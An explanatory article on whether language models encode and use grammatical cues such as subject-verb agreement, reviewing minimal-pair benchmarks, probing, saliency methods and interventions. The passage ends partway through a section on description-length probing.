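# Do language models know grammatical cues? Evidence from saliency explanations and from probing

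## Grammatical cues and what it could mean for a model to know them

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. During training on a very large body of text, the model predicts a word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This procedure includes no rules of grammar. Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that large models such as GPT-4 nevertheless hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, but that fluent output alone does not show whether a model has learned the structure of a language or only its surface patterns.

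Much of the research on that question concerns one small skill, making a verb or pronoun match the right earlier word. The rule is easy to state but hard to follow by counting which words tend to appear next to each other, since any number of words can come between the two that must match.

### The keys to the cabinet

After "The keys to the cabinet", a speaker of English continues with "are", not "is", because "keys" is plural. Linguists call this agreement, the requirement that one word match another in a feature such as number (singular or plural) or gender. The target is the word whose form the model has to predict, here the verb. The grammatical cue is the word that determines the target's form under the rules of grammar, here "keys", the main noun of the subject. "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun that is nearer to the verb and has the opposite number. It doesn't affect the verb's correct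 form, but it could mislead a model or a hurried writer. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this example to explain the problem in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, and researchers still build test sets around it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes 1,200 prompts that combine nouns such as "key" and "keys" with attractors such as "cabinets" and "cabinet", for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

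In the variant "The keys to the cabinets are", both nouns are plural. "Cabinets" has the same number as the verb but isn't its subject, so it is a same-feature word but not the grammatical cue, while "keys" is both. The difference matters because a correct "are" in this sentence doesn't show which noun led the model to predict it. Such cases are common in natural text. Linzen and colleagues give one about alluvial soils "carried in the floodwaters", where "soils" is the subject and "floodwaters" is also plural.

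Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, use the word "cue" differently, for every noun that shares the verb's number, whether or not it is the subject. Their cues are therefore what we called same-feature words above. They also apply the scheme to pronouns. In "The nun bought the son a gift because she", the target is "she", "nun" has the matching gender, and "son" is the attractor.

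### From words to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position. Part of the update, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, in amounts that depend on the tokens involved. The rest transforms each vector on its own. Researchers call the vector at a given position and layer a representation.

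After the last layer only the vector at the final position counts for the next word. Call it h. A final linear layer holds one vector u for each word in the vocabulary and scores each word by the product u · h. The model turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. For the choice between the two verb forms the sum cancels out, which leaves

log [ p(are) / p(is) ] = (u_are − u_is) · h.

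If the result is positive, the model prefers "are". In the running example, h is at the position of "cabinet", three words after "keys", so the subject can determine the verb only if information about its number moves from "keys" to "cabinet". According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a model must at least store the subject's number, move it to the position where the prediction is made, and favour the matching verb form there.

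### Behaviour, encoding and use

The statement that a model knows the cue in "The keys to the cabinet are" runs together three separate claims.

The claim about behaviour is that the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The two full sentences, one grammatical and one not, form a minimal pair, and most tests of grammar in language models compare probabilities across such pairs. The claim about encoding is that the model's representations carry the subject's number, so that someone could work out from the vectors alone that the subject is plural. The claim about use is stronger. It is that the prediction depends on the number encoded for the subject, so that if the model had represented "keys" as singular, with everything else the same, its preference would have shifted towards "is".

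A model can choose the right verb form without encoding the subject's number. One that always prefers plural verbs, for example, completes the running example correctly without registering the subject. Yao and colleagues found a similar bias, but towards the singular, in Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from training. At steps 256 and 512, out of 143,000, the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. Such a model gets "The key to the cabinet is" right every time. It would also be right more often than not on natural text, since only 32% of subjects were plural in the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected.

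Yao and colleagues guard against this by pairing "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet" and giving credit only when the model picks the right verb after both. By that standard, every model scored below 2% up to training step 512. By step 2,000, the median accuracy over ten training runs of one model size was 96.9%.

A less crude shortcut is to agree with the most recent noun. It fails on "The keys to the cabinet" but succeeds on "The keys to the cabinets", even though in both cases it uses only the number of the second noun, which isn't the subject. Shortcuts that use only nouns can often predict the verb's number correctly. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that received just the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it chose the wrong number for the verb in only 4.2% of cases.

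If a model succeeds on both of the paired openings, its preference must depend on the subject, because the openings differ only in that word. Success does not show how the preference depends on it. The model might have stored one association between "keys" and "are" and another between "children" and "are", without representing plural number as a property the two nouns share. Without further controls, a test score cannot show whether the model encodes such a property.

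Encoding without use is perhaps easier to imagine. Words enter the model as vectors, and "keys" and "key" have different ones. Linzen and colleagues examined the word vectors of their own network, an LSTM (a type that predates the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models). The direction along which the vectors varied most corresponded almost perfectly to whether a noun was singular or plural. The number of "keys" was therefore available at the position of "keys" from the start. If that information never reached the end of the sentence and the prediction followed "cabinet", the model would write "is", though the subject's number could still be found in its representations.

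The subject's number can also reach the final position without affecting the model's choice of verb. Suppose that the last vector at that position has the form h = r + n·d, where n is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, d is a fixed direction and r is everything else. Then the subject's number adds n · (u_are − u_is) · d to the log ratio above. If d is at right angles to u_are − u_is, that amount is zero, so the choice between "are" and "is" does not depend on the number, even though one can read it from the vector along d.

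This is an invented case, but dissociations of a similar kind do turn up. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets and could read off from the vectors, with moderate accuracy, how many brackets were open at each point. Removing the directions that carried this information left the accuracy of the harder models unchanged. (Their additional tests suggest that the attention step does draw on these directions to some extent, so even here the separation is not perfectly clean.)

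A model can use a cue and still give the wrong answer. A plural subject may raise the log ratio by 2 while a singular attractor lowers it by 3, so the model writes "is" even though the subject's number affected the ratio. Yao and colleagues report that the mistakes one of their models still made at the end of training occurred in sentences with an attractor. Use is therefore a matter of degree, and an error is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the cue.

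### Probes, saliency scores and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's representations. For the running example, the researcher would collect the vectors at the position of "cabinet" from many sentences, label each with the number of the subject, train the classifier, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy is evidence that the vectors encode the subject's number, but it does not by itself show whether the model uses that information.

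A saliency score, also called an attribution, estimates how much an input word mattered to one particular prediction. For the prediction "are", every word from "The" to "cabinet" gets a score, including "keys". The simplest methods measure how quickly the model's score for "are" would change if the word's vector were altered slightly. Saliency therefore estimates how much the model used each word as a whole, so a high score for "keys" does not show whether its plural form or its meaning mattered.

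An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to something inside the model, made to see whether the prediction changes. It directly tests whether the model uses a piece of information. The common internal version is activation patching. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes its steps, which are easy to apply to the cabinet example. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and stores its internal values, then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" but replaces one component's value with the stored one. If the model's preference moves from "are" towards "is", that component carried information that the prediction depended on.

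Yao and colleagues used swaps of this kind to locate a set of 18 neurons and one attention head (a single unit of the attention mechanism) in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. Exchanging the values of these components moved the verb preference 83% as far as exchanging the subject itself. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in a much smaller Pythia model, where adding or removing a single feature that marks plural nouns for people and animals shifts the form of the verb.

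### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a prediction, such as a set of saliency scores, can be good in two unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call it plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Scores that attribute "are" to "keys" are highly plausible, because "keys" is the subject of the verb. But if the model always prefers plural verbs, the same scores are unfaithful. Conversely, scores that single out a seemingly irrelevant word may be faithful, because the model may rely on irrelevant words. Ding and Koehn show a sentence about "the fact" in which the verb form is correct but the scores point away from the subject. The scores alone don't show whether the method or the model is at fault.

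Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and with grammar it is especially tempting to do so because everyone already knows the right answer. Plausibility is also much easier to check. A model's decision process cannot be observed directly, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. Each proxy rests on its own assumptions, and the results can differ between tasks and models. Ding and Koehn use consistency as their proxy, which requires the pattern of scores to stay roughly the same when "nun" is replaced by "woman" and "son" by "boy". This is a reasonable requirement, but a method could meet it and still point to the wrong word every time.

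### Letters in a pond

Millière and Buckner use an analogy to illustrate the gap between encoding and use. If someone threw block letters that spell a word into a pond, one might recover the word from the ripples with good enough instruments, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it. Similarly, a successful probe alone shows little more than that the information left a trace a decoder can recover.

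In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) notes that machine learning counts any internal vector as a "representation", whereas in philosophy the word has a fuller sense, in which a representation helps to explain what a system does. Harding proposes three criteria for the fuller sense: the model's activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria correspond closely to encoding and use as described above. Ordinary probing tests only the first, and Millière and Buckner conclude that testing the others requires interventions.

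The criterion of misrepresentation is more contentious. Harding includes it because an account of representation should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, and that criteria tied to a single task make explanations less general. The second objection has little force for agreement, since the disputed claim is about a single task, the choice of a verb form. The criterion also helps distinguish two possible causes of an agreement error. A model that writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" may represent the subject as singular, in which case correcting that number inside the model should fix the verb. Or it may correctly represent the subject as plural while "cabinet" has more influence on the verb, in which case its representation of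 the subject needs no correction.

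## The case from correct predictions

Some researchers treat success on well-designed tests as evidence of grammatical knowledge, whatever goes on inside the model. Suppose a model keeps choosing the right verb form in sentences where it would get the wrong one by agreeing with the nearest noun, guessing from meaning or always picking the singular. Those strategies can't explain its success, so the most plausible remaining explanation is that it matches the verb to the subject. The strength of this argument depends on which shortcuts the test sentences rule out. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built several sets of sentences, each ruling out shortcuts that earlier sets had allowed.

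### Attractors

Linzen and colleagues cut off about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences just before a present-tense verb and had a network predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The most important sentences are those where the last noun before the verb is an attractor, because agreeing with the most recent noun always gives the wrong answer there. An LSTM that they trained for this task chose the wrong number in 6.5% of these cases when the subject was singular and in 5.4% when it was plural. The network that received only the common nouns did well on ordinary sentences but was wrong in 46.4% of these cases, so the order of the nouns is not enough to solve them.

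The training had supplied the correct grammatical number for every sentence, so this was not yet a result about language models. When Linzen and colleagues trained a similar network only to predict the next word, the error rate over all sentences rose from 0.83% to 6.78%, and in the hardest cases the network did worse than chance. A Google language model with about a billion parameters, among the best of its time, made errors in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn agreement from word prediction alone.

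*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) largely overturned that conclusion with the same type of network. Its LSTM learned only from word prediction, but after a careful search for good training settings it did nearly as well as the specially trained network on the 2016 sentences. The paper did not establish which of the differences in training mattered.

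### Grammatical nonsense

Even when a sentence contains an attractor, a model could use meaning to choose the correct verb form without identifying the subject. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To exclude this, Gulordava and colleagues took sentences from grammatically annotated collections in four languages, with at least three words between the grammatical cue and the target. They made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same part of speech and the same grammatical features, leaving words such as "the" and "for" unchanged. One version begins "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and", after which the model should still prefer "finds" to "find".

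| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

The five-word model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, and on nonsense it did about as well as a rule that always picks the more frequent form. So familiar phrases can't account for the LSTM's accuracy, and meaning can account for only part of it. The LSTM's drop of 7 to 14 points may reflect some reliance on meaning or familiar combinations. A drop of this size is still compatible with knowing the grammar, because native speakers of Italian also fell from 94.5% to 88.4% on the same test. The English figures are the weakest of the four and rest on only 41 original sentences.

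### Templates and balanced numbers

Difficult constructions are rare in ordinary text, and singular subjects are more common than plural ones. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. In a template such as "The farmer near the parents smiles", each noun appears in the singular and in the plural, which gives four combinations in equal numbers. A model that always picks the singular verb, or always agrees with the nearest noun, gets only half of them right, although one of these shortcuts would score 68% on the Wikipedia sentences of 2016. Agreeing with the first noun fails in other templates, such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles".

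An LSTM was right on 94% of these sentences when the subject was next to the verb. Its accuracy fell to 57% when a phrase like "near the parents" came between them, and to 50% with a clause like "that the parents love". People scored 85% on both of the harder types. Even when the subject was next to the verb, the LSTM's accuracy varied with the verb, from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims". Marvin and Linzen say one would not expect this variation from a network with a fully abstract representation of number.

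The two groups reached surprisingly different results in the same year, even though they used the same type of network and Marvin and Linzen took their training text and settings from Gulordava and colleagues. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their sentences were harder, but the two groups also used different scoring methods. Gulordava and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two verb forms, whereas Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Marvin and Linzen note that, even in the difficult clauses, their LSTM typically gave the grammatical verb the higher probability at the point where the verb occurred.

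The results also depend on which verbs are tested. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) tested a much wider set of verbs and found that models had trouble with agreement on verbs that were unlikely in the context. The forms were mostly correct when the score reflected the verbs a model would probably produce. A model may therefore write good English without having a rule that covers every verb.

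### BLiMP and its scoring rule

The most widely used test of this kind is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), for which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs covering twelve areas of grammar. Six sets test subject-verb agreement. Others test reflexive pronouns, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" against "herself", or grammar unrelated to agreement. The vocabulary exceeds 3,000 words, where Marvin and Linzen had used fewer than 200, so a shortcut tied to a few words would not help a model much. Twenty people judged a sample from every set, and their majority verdict matched the intended answer in 96.4% of pairs.

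A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total log-probability. The total is the sum, over all words, of the logarithm of each word's probability given the words before it:

log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Take "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old", with invented numbers. Suppose that the model gives "are" a probability of 0.10 and "is" 0.04, and that it gives "old" 0.010 after "are" and 0.008 after "is". In natural logarithms:

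| Part of the sentence | with "are" | with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| verb | −2.30 | −3.22 |
| old | −4.61 | −4.83 |
| Total | −26.91 | −28.05 |

The grammatical sentence wins by 1.14, which makes it about three times as probable as the other. The opening contributes nothing to the difference because the two sentences share it. This is also why the test uses pairs. The probability of a single sentence depends on its length, its topic and its rarer words, and only a comparison with a near-identical sentence removes most of that. (Some researchers train probes to separate grammaticality from probability instead.)

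Words after the verb can change the outcome. Suppose "numerous" replaces "old" and the model now prefers the wrong verb, with a probability of 0.04 for "are" and 0.10 for "is". If "numerous" has a probability of 0.006 after "are" but only 0.0002 after "is", the products are 0.00024 and 0.00002, and the model is scored as correct even though it would have written "is". Warstadt and colleagues raise this possibility, and they compared the whole-sentence rule with two alternatives. One compares only the probabilities of the two verb forms after a shared opening. The other keeps the verb fixed and changes the subject, so that "eats" should be more probable after "The cat" than after "The cats". A general bias towards singular verbs doesn't affect this second comparison, because it raises both probabilities alike. Averaged over many sets, all three rules gave similar scores. On subject-verb agreement,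 however, Transformer-XL, an early transformer, did much worse on whole sentences, apparently because the irrelevant words at the end often outweighed a correct preference at the verb.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses another variant, which divides the total log probability by the number of tokens. This doesn't change which sentence scores higher if both have the same number of tokens. But if one verb form splits into two tokens, a sentence with a total of −27 over nine tokens (an average of −3) scores higher than one with −26 over eight (−3.25), even though the second sentence is more probable.

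GPT-2, the strongest model that Warstadt and colleagues tested, scored 81.5% overall, against 88.6% for individual people. It came closer to people on subject-verb agreement, with 89.0% against 90.9%, while a model based on five-word sequences scored 60.3%. GPT-2 also did almost as well with irregular plurals such as "men" as with regular ones, which is evidence against the idea that it merely looks for a final "s". But attractors lowered its accuracy by 22 points.

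According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues give a good answer to the complaint about plausibility. Both sentences of a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. The complaint about variety is harder to dismiss, because a shortcut that fits a template will fit most of the thousand pairs made from it.

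### What 337 articles add up to

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed research on syntax in transformers. They searched by keyword, followed the references of six earlier reviews, and found 636 candidate articles up to July 2025. They kept the 337 that tested syntactic knowledge empirically and recorded 32 facts about each, including its languages and methods. This produced 3,074 individual results. The review excludes LSTMs, so its figures don't include the early experiments on agreement.

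Twenty-five of the articles reported BLiMP scores, which averaged 72%, where guessing would give 50%. That average is below GPT-2's score from 2019, presumably because it pools strong models with small or briefly trained ones. The case from behaviour is strongest for agreement, the kind of grammatical cue at issue here. Every category of agreement had a median above 85%, while medians stayed below 75% in most areas that involve both syntax and meaning, such as the choice between "him" and "himself", the use of words like "ever" that need a negative context, and restrictions on quantifiers.

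The review also found that models that do well in one area tend to do well in the others. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign of a general syntactic ability. The finding counts against the idea that models succeed through unrelated tricks, one for each construction, though a larger model trained on more text might have learned more tricks of every kind.

These results may not generalize to other languages and models. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. BERT, an early transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, accounts for 30% of all results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Since scores rise with size and training data, the averages probably understate how well current models can do on the same pairs.

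For other languages, the review draws on 1,557 accuracy scores from outside the standard benchmarks, covering 113 languages. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step on a five-level scale of a language's digital resources. Models again scored above average on agreement, but a single multilingual study supplied 77% of the agreement scores.

Larger multilingual tests have started to appear. Earlier sets mostly covered one language each, such as the 16,000 Chinese pairs and 82,711 German items that *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains 128,321 pairs in 101 languages and tests agreement in number, person and gender. Indo-European languages dominate it, partly because this kind of agreement is more common in them. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*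 (2026) builds pairs from templates in fifteen languages, including a version of the cabinet sentence and pronoun pairs such as "James/Mary lied because he/she".

### Why ask for more than behaviour?

All these scores concern outputs, and someone who wants internal evidence will object to that. Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, gives a reason to think outputs are enough, at least in principle. He says linguists commonly see a linguistic theory as a system that predicts which sentences a speaker would accept. A trained language model makes such predictions for any sentence, so one can treat it as a theory of the language and judge it by whether its predictions are right.

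Comparison with people supports the same conclusion. Warstadt and colleagues note that acceptability judgements are the main behavioural evidence linguists use for human competence. Linguists credit speakers with knowledge of agreement because they say "the keys are" and reject "the keys is", without first locating plural number in their brains. Anyone who holds models to a stricter standard should explain why.

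Models are known to pass tests by routes no person would take. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, mentions models that label two sentences as contradictory merely because a negation word is present. Li's remedy is a better test. Linguists have described precisely what makes a sentence grammatical, so they can remove such giveaways from their materials, which is rarely possible with ordinary text and crowdsourced labels. Examining a model's internal representations has its own problem. Warstadt and colleagues argue that training a classifier on them makes it hard to tell what the model knew from what the classifier learned. A minimal-pair test avoids this problem because it involves no extra training.

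The reply is persuasive within its limited scope because, as with the paired openings of the cabinet sentence, a model that gets all four combinations of singular and plural right must be using the subject's number.

### Right answers without a source

Warstadt and colleagues, who built these tests, think it unlikely that GPT-2 could match people on subject-verb agreement without a concept of number that goes beyond particular words. But they say that ruling this out would take other evidence, such as tests with invented words. They also give an example of a misleading success. After "knew what", a clause must lack an object ("Brett knew what many waiters find"), and after "knew that" it normally must not. Models did fairly well at rejecting sentences that had an object after "knew what", but failed to reject sentences that lacked one after "knew that". Testing only the first kind would have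 suggested that the models had learned the rule.

Baroni concedes more, writing that tests of familiar patterns have so far served as a sanity check and that networks differing only in their random starting values can generalise in quite different ways. He says researchers need to understand a network's mechanism to get interesting predictions from it. His example is a study of LSTMs in which a few units carried the subject's number over long distances while the rest of the network followed cruder heuristics. The researchers therefore predicted that in "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired" the inner verb, "like", would cause more errors than the outer verb, "is", although the outer verb is further from its subject. The prediction held for the networks and, more weakly, for people.

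The main limit of this evidence for grammatical cues, as with "The keys to the cabinets are", is that a right answer does not show which word produced it. One BLiMP pair contrasts "These casseroles disgust Kayla" with "disgusts". "Casseroles" is the subject, but "these" is also plural, and a model that relied on "these" alone would get the pair right. Similarly, some of the easiest Italian sentences used by Gulordava and colleagues had adjectives between the cue and the target that carried the same number, so a model could rely on those nearer words instead of the cue.

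## The case from probing representations

A correct verb form doesn't show what information the model had when it chose the form. Researchers use probing to look for that information directly in the model's vectors. The evidence is strongest when the probe is very simple and the test sentences contain nouns that were not in its training data. If a single direction in the vectors still separates plural subjects from singular ones, the model must represent "keys" and "children" alike in some respect, because a separate association for each noun would not be enough to produce this result.

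### A linear probe for the subject's number

The researcher needs many sentence openings of the form "The keys to the cabinet", with varied nouns in both positions. The four combinations of singular and plural must be equally common, so that the second noun gives no hint of the subject's number. The researcher runs each opening through the model, whose weights stay fixed, saves each layer's vector at the last noun, and labels it 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.

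For each layer separately, the probe computes

p(plural) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the saved vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b, to make the correct labels of the training sentences as probable as possible. The result is a flat boundary through the space of vectors, and the probe answers "plural" for everything on one side of it.

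The subjects of the test sentences should be nouns that did not occur in training. Otherwise the probe could memorise that vectors with a trace of "keys" get the label 1. With new nouns this doesn't help, and the probe can beat 50% only if the new plurals have something in common with the old ones. (A tokenizer that splits "keys" into "key" and "s" weakens the test, since what they have in common may just be the token "s".)

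Comparing layers is another control. Before the first layer, the vector at "cabinet" is the same whether the sentence began with "key" or "keys", so a probe trained there can't do better than chance. If accuracy rises to, say, 95% ten layers later, the layers in between must have carried information about the subject's number to "cabinet".

Another reason to prefer a linear probe, besides simplicity, is that the model's final step is also a linear readout, which multiplies h by u_are − u_is. Whatever a linear probe finds in the last layer is therefore in a form that the output step could use, even if it doesn't.

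### Number over time in a recurrent network

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, probed the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries two vectors from each word to the next, a hidden state and a memory cell, so researchers can follow a piece of information through the sentence. They trained their probes on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one and on sentences where it did the reverse.

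Probes on the memory cell in the second of the LSTM's two layers identified the correct grammatical number 91% of the time when the LSTM went on to predict the correct verb form, and 65% of the time when it didn't. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%. These are averages over all positions in the sentence, and accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb.

Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position and tested it at all the others, to find out whether the LSTM encodes the subject's number in the same way until it reaches the verb. In sentences that the LSTM handled correctly, probes trained between the subject and the verb worked well at the other positions in between, but a probe trained at the subject transferred poorly. The LSTM seems to encode number in at least two forms, one at and around the subject and another for keeping it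 in memory. Someone who trained a probe only at the subject would have wrongly concluded that the number was lost soon afterwards.

In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were less accurate from the start, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the states no longer contained the information. But the probes were choosing between two answers, so to score below chance they must have predicted the attractor's number more often than the subject's. This suggests more than a loss of information, and would be misrepresentation in Harding's sense.

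The researchers also used the probes to correct the errors. They ran the LSTM on sentences such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests" and paused it just after the subject, where its encoding of the subject's number was often already corrupted. They then used the probes to alter the hidden state and the memory cell before running the LSTM on the rest of the sentence. They report a large increase in its accuracy on the verb. This is better evidence than any probe accuracy that the LSTM uses the encoded number, since changing information it did not use should not have improved its accuracy.

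### The parse tree as distances

Agreement also requires the model to connect the verb with the right noun. Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to look for such connections. It relies on the dependency tree, a diagram in which a link joins each word to the word it depends on. In "Keys to the cabinet vanish", "keys" is linked to "vanish" as its subject, "cabinet" is linked to "keys", and "to" and "the" are both linked to "cabinet". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. Although "cabinet" is next to the verb in the sentence, it is two links away in the tree, while "keys" is one link away.

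The probe looks for a linear map B after which distances between vectors match distances in the tree. In the notation of Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, the probe's distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts B to reduce the average absolute difference between d(i, j) and the true distance across all pairs of words in a sentence.

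Squaring the distance lets vectors reproduce a tree exactly. Suppose each link has its own dimension, and crossing the link changes only that coordinate, by 1. If "keys" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), then "vanish" is at (1, 0, 0, 0), "cabinet" at (0, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (0, 1, 1, 0) and "the" at (0, 1, 0, 1). "To" and "vanish" differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their ordinary distance is √3 and their squared distance is 3, the number of links between them.

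To score the probe, a researcher builds a tree from its distances. Starting with the closest pair, one adds links in order of distance and skips any that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The score is the share of the true links that this tree contains. Here is the procedure with invented distances:

| Pair | Links apart in the true tree | Probe's distance | In the probe's tree |
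|---|---|---|---|
| the, cabinet | 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| cabinet, vanish | 2 | 1.0 | yes |
| keys, vanish | 1 | 1.1 | yes |
| keys, to | 2 | 1.2 | yes |
| to, cabinet | 1 | 1.3 | no |
| keys, cabinet | 1 | 1.4 | no |
| to, the | 2 | 1.9 | no |
| keys, the | 2 | 2.2 | no |
| the, vanish | 3 | 2.4 | no |
| to, vanish | 3 | 2.6 | no |

The probe's tree contains two of the four true links, so the score is 50%. The probe links the verb to its subject, but also to "cabinet".

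The numbers are invented, but Diego-Simón and colleagues found this error. They trained structural probes, and a variant that also captures the type and direction of each link, on 11,827 sentences of English web text. The vectors came from layer 16 of three models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and a large version of BERT. For testing, they added 80,000 sentences generated from templates. Even when only one phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in the cabinet sentence, the probes tended to link the verb to both nouns and miss the link between the preposition and its noun. The problem was somewhat milder with BERT.

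In simple sentences with only adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered the probe's accuracy on the subject-verb link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second noun also interfered more when it had the same number as the subject, so "The keys to the cabinets" is harder for the probe than "The keys to the cabinet". The reverse is true when a model has to choose the verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe tends to associate the verb with any nearby noun whose form is compatible with it.

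Word predictability had little effect on the probes' performance, so they don't seem to be relying on common word combinations. They also recovered far more grammatical links than the raw vectors or a rule based on word distance. But most links in ordinary text join neighbouring words, so a good average is weak evidence that the probes can recover the link between a verb and a distant subject.

The cause of the failure is unclear. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention that long links are scarce in the training text, that models may store trees in a form no linear map can recover, and that the models themselves may make errors. The last explanation is hard to reconcile with how often models choose the right verb in sentences with long links, unless they do so without representing the link.

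### Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

The main objection to probing, raised by Warstadt and colleagues, is that the probe may have learned the property on its own. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, illustrates the problem. It applied probes with two hidden layers to a recurrent network that had learned to fill in missing word endings. The probes could largely recover the information needed for the right ending even where the network had predicted a wrong one. The network may have failed to use what it had encoded, or the probes, which were powerful enough to do some computing of their own, may have computed something that the network had not. The review by Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing studies report success, which raises the question of what result would count as a failure.

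Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for parts of speech. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it for every occurrence of that word. In a version for number, "keys" might always be A, "dogs" always B and "cabinet" always A. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

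Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In a hypothetical example, a linear probe scores 95% on grammatical number and 65% on the control, while a larger probe scores 96% and 92%. Their selectivities are 30 and 4 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 96% is weak evidence that the vectors encode number. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with several layers, at similar accuracy.

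Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controls but object to this control because a lookup table can solve it. The table returns a word's label if the word occurred in training and the most common label otherwise. If 10% of the words in the test text are new and 60% of the labels differ from the most common one, the table is right in 1 − 0.10 × 0.60 = 94% of cases, without any trained parameters. A high control score therefore doesn't prove that the probe is complex.

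The control score also depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a trained model and on a copy with random weights. All three probing methods it compared scored substantially lower on the random copy. Presumably the trained model's vectors make words easier to tell apart. Low selectivity may therefore reflect a good representation of word identity rather than a probe that has learned too much.

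Neither difficulty matters much for the number probe described earlier. When all the test subjects are new, memorised labels don't help, so the control score stays near 50% whatever the probe's size.

### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort of reaching it. Imagine two people who both have the vectors, only one of whom knows the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a probe and then send whatever the probe leaves uncertain. The total length of the message is

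L = K + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where K is the cost of describing the probe and p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of vector i.

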